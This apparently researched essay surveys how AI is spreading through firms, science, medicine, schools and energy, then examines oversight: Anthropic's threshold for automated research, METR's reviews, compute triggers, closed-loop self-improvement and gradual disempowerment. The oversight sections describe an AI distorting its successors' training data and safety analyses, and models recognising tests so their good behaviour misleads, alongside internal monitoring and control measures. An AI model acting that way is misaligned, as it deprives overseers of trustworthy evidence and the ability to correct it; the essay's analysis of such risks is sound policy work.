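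Other counts of firms using AI are much higher. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% said their firms actively used AI (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). Among businesses whose payments pass through one financial company, Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). These businesses may not be typical, so FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) goes beyond the data when it states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI that month.

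The Census survey is the best guide to the trend, although the bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order now requires, which may confuse some respondents. In the last results before the switch to that term, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five.

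The share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is slightly more than the 22% or so that firms had expected by autumn. If the share keeps growing at that rate along the logistic curve that energy historians use, it would take almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and would reach half of firms around the end of 2028. American railways took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% when they replaced steam locomotives. AI is therefore spreading among firms somewhat faster than a quick substitution of the past, but the timescales are broadly similar.

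A firm counts as a user, however, if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks, which it can do without reorganizing its work. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of users had AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and least often production, distribution and purchasing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had used AI to replace any tasks, 71% had replaced only a few.

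These answers allow a rough estimate of how many firms have gone further. At most a third of firms using AI had replaced any tasks, and about three in ten of those had replaced more than a few. That is at most about a tenth of firms using AI, or 2% of all firms. This is a generous estimate of how many have reorganised, since a company can replace many tasks without changing how it works. The answers date from the winter of 2025–26, before the strongest coding agents came out, and the share has probably risen since.

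| What people counted | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion | September 2026 |
| Americans using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US firms using AI in any function | 24.6% | October 2026 |
| US firms that had replaced more than a few tasks | About 2% at most | Winter 2025–26 |

### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

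People's limited use of AI at work helps to explain why. The essay cites a study of August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that AI saved a quarter of the time people spent using it. On that assumption, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

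So far, building AI infrastructure has probably raised growth more than using AI has. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios reported that investment in AI infrastructure was one reason for the government's upward revision. Building a data centre adds to national output whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it.

Firms' answers to surveys suggest that AI has had almost no effect on jobs. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 2.3% said it had increased and 2.0% said it had decreased. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8% and 2.6%. But only about 5% of firms used AI then, so even if every one of them reported an effect, some of the 5.4% that did so were not using AI. Some respondents must have answered carelessly,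 and the survey could easily miss a small real effect.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms were more likely to cut jobs if they had put AI into more functions and invested more in their operations. When the analysis controlled for both factors, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to cut jobs. If that pattern holds, the effect on employment will depend on how fast firms reorganise, and today's figures, which show little effect, come mostly from firms that have not yet done so.

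*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November report on hiring by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly hired fewer people instead of laying workers off.

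AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The decline began in the spring of 2023, and that September only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Those other causes less easily explain the evidence about beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements open to entry-level applicants was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

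Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll records also showed the fall in young programmers' employment, found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, and the result held when they excluded technology companies. AI has therefore probably kept some young people out of their first office job, though nobody yet knows how many of the missing 1.5 million it accounts for.

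### How a bottleneck moves in science

Scientists use AI more than most other workers, so their experience may show what other professions can expect. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

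Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten promising compounds a month and can test eight, so their backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas but they can still test only eight, the backlog grows by twelve. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing alone made up more than half of their scientific use, which fits the idea that AI speeds up desk work but not laboratory testing.

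The extra ideas are still useful despite the queue, because AI can help the laboratory choose which ones to test. If one in ten compounds normally works, but two in ten of those chosen with AI's help do, the laboratory doubles its discoveries with the same number of tests. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do very well. AI may become good at choosing experiments well before it becomes good at running them.

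Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The growing backlog is more convincing evidence, because a scientist who wanted to make AI look good would have little reason to report it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pattern in office work. Earlier software has already sped up the tasks it could easily handle, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other people. If the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, the judge has more to read and their clients may be no better off.

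### Medicine and schools

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, even though regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI tools for their field. Narayanan observes that the reason for this demand doesn't seem to be that anyone has found a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

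Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans. They spend the rest advising other doctors, talking to patients, supervising scans and teaching. Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans, and insurers and courts still expect a named physician to be responsible for the result. A hospital that let software sign reports alone would take on a new legal risk and save only part of a radiologist's salary.

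But medicine isn't slow to use AI. The share of American health care and social assistance businesses using it rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, above the average for all firms. Much of this is work such as transcribing dictated notes, where a doctor can easily spot mistakes. Alexander is right that doctors have started using AI without waiting for medical institutions to adapt. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that those institutions have hardly changed who makes the decisions, since AI is used to assist people who were already responsible for them.

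Schools have no such person between the AI and the harm they fear. Teachers assign essays so that students will put effort into writing them, and a student who has AI write the essay skips that effort, however good the result. A hospital, by contrast, wants a correct diagnosis and need not care how much effort the doctor spent on it.

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI. According to *Education Week*, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. New York had also blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, but dropped that ban four months later. The new restrictions may last longer because schools now know more about what they want to prevent, but schools cannot enforce them on the phones students use at home.

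School administrators have little research to guide them. A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, though neither use helped consistently. A blanket ban therefore removes the more promising use along with the worse one. A temporary ban may still be reasonable, because a district can lift it in a week, whereas students who spend three years without learning to write cannot easily catch up.

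### Electricity, contracts and local votes

AI needs little new equipment in the office but a great deal elsewhere, including in data centres. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the electricity generated worldwide. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that their use would grow by about 16% a year, to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI accounting for three-quarters of the increase.

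The world could supply that much, but developers want it soon and in a few places. They can build a data centre in two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country typically takes four to eight. The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that some will never open. Power equipment, memory and chip packaging are also in short supply.

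These grid delays slow AI companies more than their customers. If computing costs keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, existing data centres will be able to do far more of today's work next year without a new power line. An insurer that wants to settle simple claims with a current model probably won't have to wait for a new electrical transformer, but a company that wants to train a much larger model, or to run thousands of experiments in the hope of an intelligence explosion, may well have to. Grid delays therefore slow the events that the threshold view predicts more than those that the transition view predicts.

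Spending commitments work in the opposite direction. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take about 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third, it would take less than two years. Only a company that expects very rapid growth would sign such contracts, and once it has signed them, it has to pursue that growth.

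This is a familiar kind of lock-in. A supplier with computers to pay for has good reason to cut prices and help customers through the difficult early stages of adoption, as Detroit Edison did when it offered manufacturers free engineering. OpenAI already sends engineers to work with customers such as John Deere, the maker of farm machinery, and with farmers directly. The commitments could therefore speed up adoption, and they make a deliberate slowdown more expensive for everyone who has lent money or built a factory relying on them. The lock-in is uneven, because AI chips lose most of their value within several years, while a gas-fired power station may run for thirty or more, whatever happens to the data centre it was built to serve.

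Local opposition to data centres has grown as more are built. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Residents of a town that rejects a data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere, so each vote delays a project but does little to slow the spread of AI. Many such votes together could have a larger effect by pushing developers towards the few places that still welcome them, where the grid may already lack spare capacity. Residents have the most influence at the time of these votes, because once a data centre opens, the county starts to rely on its taxes and the utility spends decades recovering the cost of the new power lines from its customers.

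## Oversight built around a capability threshold

People who hold the threshold view think decisions inside a handful of AI companies matter far more than those of county boards and school districts, which can influence where data centres go and whether pupils use chatbots. They want alignment and oversight work to focus on the few developers that might automate AI research, on the models those developers use internally before release, and above all on the first system able to do that research without people.

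Their reason is that nobody may be able to correct a failure there. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can recall the cars, but an AI that does research for its own developer helps to write its successor's training data and analyse its successor's safety tests. If it has learned to make results look better than they are, the next model may learn to do the same, and staff investigating the problem will be using analysis that the AI has already distorted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI used widely inside a major AI company could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

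Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. For internal use, Anthropic monitors its models' actions, restricts some of their work to isolated computing environments, and reviews changes to its code. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Claude, one of the systems assessed, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

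No company can take the strictest precautions with every model, so developers and legislators have looked for a trigger to determine when those precautions should begin.

### Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, does not seem close to being able to do this, according to the document Anthropic published with it.

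The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

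In the policy's example of doubled progress, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so progress has doubled if the company achieves an 81-fold improvement in one year.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a serious risk of this kind. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Anthropic's own tests had become too easy for the model. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

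By August the answer was much less clear. Anthropic still denied in its public risk report that AI had doubled the company's speed, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

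METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the company's report covered. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR calls this an early-warning threshold and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

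Anthropic then changed its position over a series of investor documents, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares. On 26 October it warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace three days later. Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

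On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Cotra and Anthropic both now answer yes, but she relies on past progress while the company relies on progress it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news.

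### Why a doubling is hard to establish

The available estimates fall on both sides of two.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Just short |
| Benchmarks, Anthropic's released models | about 1.7 | No |
| Benchmarks, with recent unreleased models added | about 1.9 | Just short |
| Benchmarks, all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
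| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Either |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | about 2 | Borderline |

More careful statistics would not settle the matter. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The second row, from Mowshowitz, suggests that an outsider applying Anthropic's rule to public data would have been more likely to answer no.

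The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period. If progress in that period was 20% faster than the average, a measured speedup of 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

The condition about causes is easy to meet, because Anthropic's rule requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace of progress would be stricter. If METR's guess of 80% for AI's share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which falls short of doubling. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate, which puts AI's share below half, might satisfy Anthropic's condition. That condition would have been an obstacle in 2025, because Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors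 had caused that year's speedup.

Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores measure finished research and a company that waited for a clear trend would always act months late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic had METR remove the forecasts for future models, among other material, from its assessment, and the filing omits the models' names, the expected acceleration and the date. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for interpreting the policy, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

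In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz titles his discussion of the company's threshold definitions "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". That is a reasonable way to treat a figure of 1.97 in an early warning. A false alarm leads to some extra security and paperwork, while a missed warning could leave a company without safeguards when it most needs them. Anthropic was right to answer yes before the number was beyond dispute, though the same looseness would be harder to defend if the company had used it to keep answering no.

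### What Anthropic has to do now

Anthropic's current policy does not require it to stop training. Under its stricter earlier policy, according to Semafor, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

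Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, so the threshold did not trigger all of this work.

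The policy sets a higher standard for the whole industry. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither the most capable states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic will not commit to meeting this standard alone, because it argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It has promised to keep to the standard in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. This argument has some merit, but it makes the most important consequences of Anthropic's threshold depend on companies that use different thresholds.

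The policy also requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can withhold information from them only when it must do so to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic says that its research as a whole has met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 has not. If the policy is read literally, the announcement of 10 November may not yet have made an outside review compulsory.

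Timing is another weakness. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but at double the earlier pace, six months bring as much progress as a year used to. The policy partly allows for this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if the company finds that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks. More awkwardly, Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, even though the main advantage of choosing a threshold beforehand is that people can work out the implications before they reach it.

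### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to see only what a company chose to send them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that, under this older arrangement, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust that the company had not used these powers.

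On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

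This arrangement suits the threshold view because the most important model may be one that no customer has used. An evaluator who is on site when a new model arrives can see how it affects the pace of research before public benchmark scores exist. Access still has limits, since Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment METR finished in October.

The comparison with banks also leaves out that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can publish a warning, after which the company decides what to do.

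### Three other kinds of trigger

Governments and other companies have chosen different things to measure. The last two rows describe versions from 2025.

| Trigger | What counts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer notifies the European Commission, which rules on any objection | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
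| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer, which the state can take to court | Published safety information and incident reports, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Danger levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Stronger safeguards, and at the top level a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
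| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | The arrival of AGI | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Changes to payments and to Microsoft's rights over research |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough for the European rules to apply but only about an eighth of the Californian threshold.

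The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law is due to follow in January 2027. A federal reporting rule with the same threshold as California's lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that contained it.

These limits become less effective over time because developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching either limit. The European Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models as risky and changing its limit.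 When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he objected that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

Limits on training also don't address the main worry about automated research. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers without starting a training run large enough to fall under the limits. The Californian law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

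Danger levels are closer to what people fear, but developers mostly measure them themselves and disagree on where to set them. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one sign of the "Critical" level of self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so a threefold speedup would pass it but fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, for AI that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, which leaves even more to judgment.

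A great deal of money in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its most important early investor, depended on whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The original agreement excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights and left OpenAI's board to decide when it had arrived, so the board could have cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. The companies reportedly agreed in 2023 on a financial test of about $100 billion in profits, which is easier to audit but is weak evidence of whether a machine can do most people's work.

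In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's remaining payments independent of its technological progress. Both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to make the definition work, but they changed their agreement so that very little money now depends on whether anyone declares AGI.

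### In defence of a crude line

A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit is crude too. Driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, and 30 is too fast on an icy road. But drivers know the limit in advance, and a police officer with a radar gun can prove that someone broke it without showing that the driver was dangerous.

A limit on computing power has the same advantages. A developer plans a large training run months ahead, so it knows before the model exists that the rules will apply, and it can arrange tests and security in time. Regulators can check the developer's account against records of chips and electricity, much as nuclear inspectors track fissile material. A capability test gives less notice because it can't be run until there is a model to test.

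A rule is also easier to agree on before any company reaches the threshold, because companies don't yet know who will reach it first and a strict rule might restrain a rival. Afterwards, the company that has crossed it has customers, investors and contracts that depend on it continuing. A voluntary commitment gets only part of this benefit, since Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop even before the pledge would have applied. A law is harder to abandon, though a new government can still do it, as happened with the federal reporting rule.

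A threshold can be cruder when the consequences of crossing it are less serious. A rough limit is good enough for requiring tests, because testing a large model that turns out to be harmless wastes only some money. Halting a company's research could cost billions and let a less careful competitor take the lead. Nobody should order a halt based only on the number of operations used in training, or because one analysis of benchmark scores gives 2.1 when another gives 1.9.

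### Restricting the closed loop

Some proposals would restrict fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI designs, trains and tests its successors without people. In September 2026, OpenAI treated such self-improvement as a case for restraint. Although Narayanan rejects most of the threshold view, he argues that fully autonomous self-improvement is a better target for regulation than computing power. He had already made recursive self-improvement an exception to his account of slow change.

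A closed loop is certainly closer to the danger than the size of a training run is. A modest run could be a step in an unsupervised loop, even though a very large one may produce only an excellent translator. A rule about the loop would also not apply to hospitals, universities and small companies that only use or adapt AI.

Commercial pressure works against slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's prospectus as a plan to close the loop on self-improving AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that in June Anthropic had argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause frontier development. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*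 (2026) reported that call alongside METR's finding that his own company had sped up. These positions are consistent if Anthropic would slow down only when everyone else does, which is how Mowshowitz reads the prospectus. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) agrees with Anthropic's warning but argues that the company has understated how hard self-improving AI would be to control.

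A ban on fully autonomous research would also apply late. It would not have affected Anthropic's recent acceleration, because people still made the important decisions. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more pressing to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A company could comply with the wording of a ban by keeping one person in the loop. If AI proposed 200 changes a day, a reviewer working eight hours would have about two and a half minutes for each, or about 14 seconds if it proposed 2,000.

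A workable rule would have to name the decisions that people must make, such as starting a large training run, giving a new model access to the company's systems, or changing the tests a model must pass. It would also have to give them enough time and independent information to refuse. An evaluator inside the company could check whether these people were really making the decisions by counting how often they said no.

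## Oversight spread across institutions and everyday use

People who hold the transition view expect AI to affect the public mostly through hospitals, insurers, employers, schools and government offices, so they want much of the safety work done there. For example, a clinic might use a model to decide which patients to call back first. The company that trained the model may not know about this use, but the clinic does, and its regulator, its insurer and some of its patients can find out.

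Courts can often act without any new law. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him about C$800. Companies were already responsible for what they told their customers, so the tribunal did not have to understand the model.

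Institutions have different tools for overseeing AI. Medical regulators can require a hospital to test an AI product on its own patients before relying on it. Insurers can charge a firm more if it lets AI make payments that nobody checks. Employers decide how much time workers get to review an AI's output and whether to punish them for overruling it. Users can sometimes refuse to let AI decide for them. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

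All these institutions need to learn about failures elsewhere. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. AI has no reporting system as good. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists don't cover.

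### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call their strategy resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They object that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. And if governments did limit use to a few models, a flaw in one would expose every product built on it, just as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Windows.

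In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they care more about what defenders do with those months. They recall that on the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report bugs, automating software tests and distributing security updates faster, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help, including AI that searches for weaknesses, for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot defend themselves.

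Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. Open-weight models and competing regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

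Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more systematic way to look for defences. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and ask how society could suffer less harm. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls. The AI equivalent of cutting emissions is limiting which capabilities exist and who has them, which gets harder as costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers release models without safeguards to preserve the models' quality, and that users can cheaply remove safeguards from other models.

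Bernardi and colleagues divide the remaining measures by whether they take effect before anyone uses AI harmfully, before that use succeeds, or before the initial harm leads to something worse.

| Threat | Avoid the harmful use | Defend against it | Remedy the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written emails that trick staff into revealing secrets | Make staff contact details harder to find | Train staff and limit access to sensitive files | Keep some false documents among the real ones |
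| Fake media meant to swing an election | Make interference a crime | Label where images and videos came from | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies | Agree on prosecution across borders | Share information about attacks | Maintain backup systems and repair plans |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples to prompt ideas and do not claim that each would work. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* gives governments a self-interested reason to do more. It argues that accidents are bound to recur in complex technology, so a country that copes with them well could end up ahead of the one that won the race to develop AI.

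### Gradual disempowerment

A slow transition could also end very badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI's capability never jumps suddenly and no AI tries to seize power. The argument has six steps.

1. The economy, culture and the state currently give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
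2. People influence these systems in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because they are needed. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content.
3. If AI does the work instead, people are no longer needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.
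4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as making an app as addictive as possible. AI can pursue such rewards more effectively than people can.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. If people lose enough influence everywhere at once, they may be unable to command resources or change what happens to them, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

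In the economy, the second step depends on wages. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply people with coffee because those people can pay for it, and most of them get their money from work. The early part of the change could be pleasant. In one simple model, wages rise while people still do the tasks that AI can't, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

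The state depends on people for taxes, administration and force. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. Even a dictator needs police officers, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating the police would remove that possibility.

The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruins its followers usually disappears because they die, leave or lose to healthier rivals. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology spreading after it had stopped doing people any good. This is the most speculative of the three cases, since human readers would still matter until AI had a large audience of other AI.

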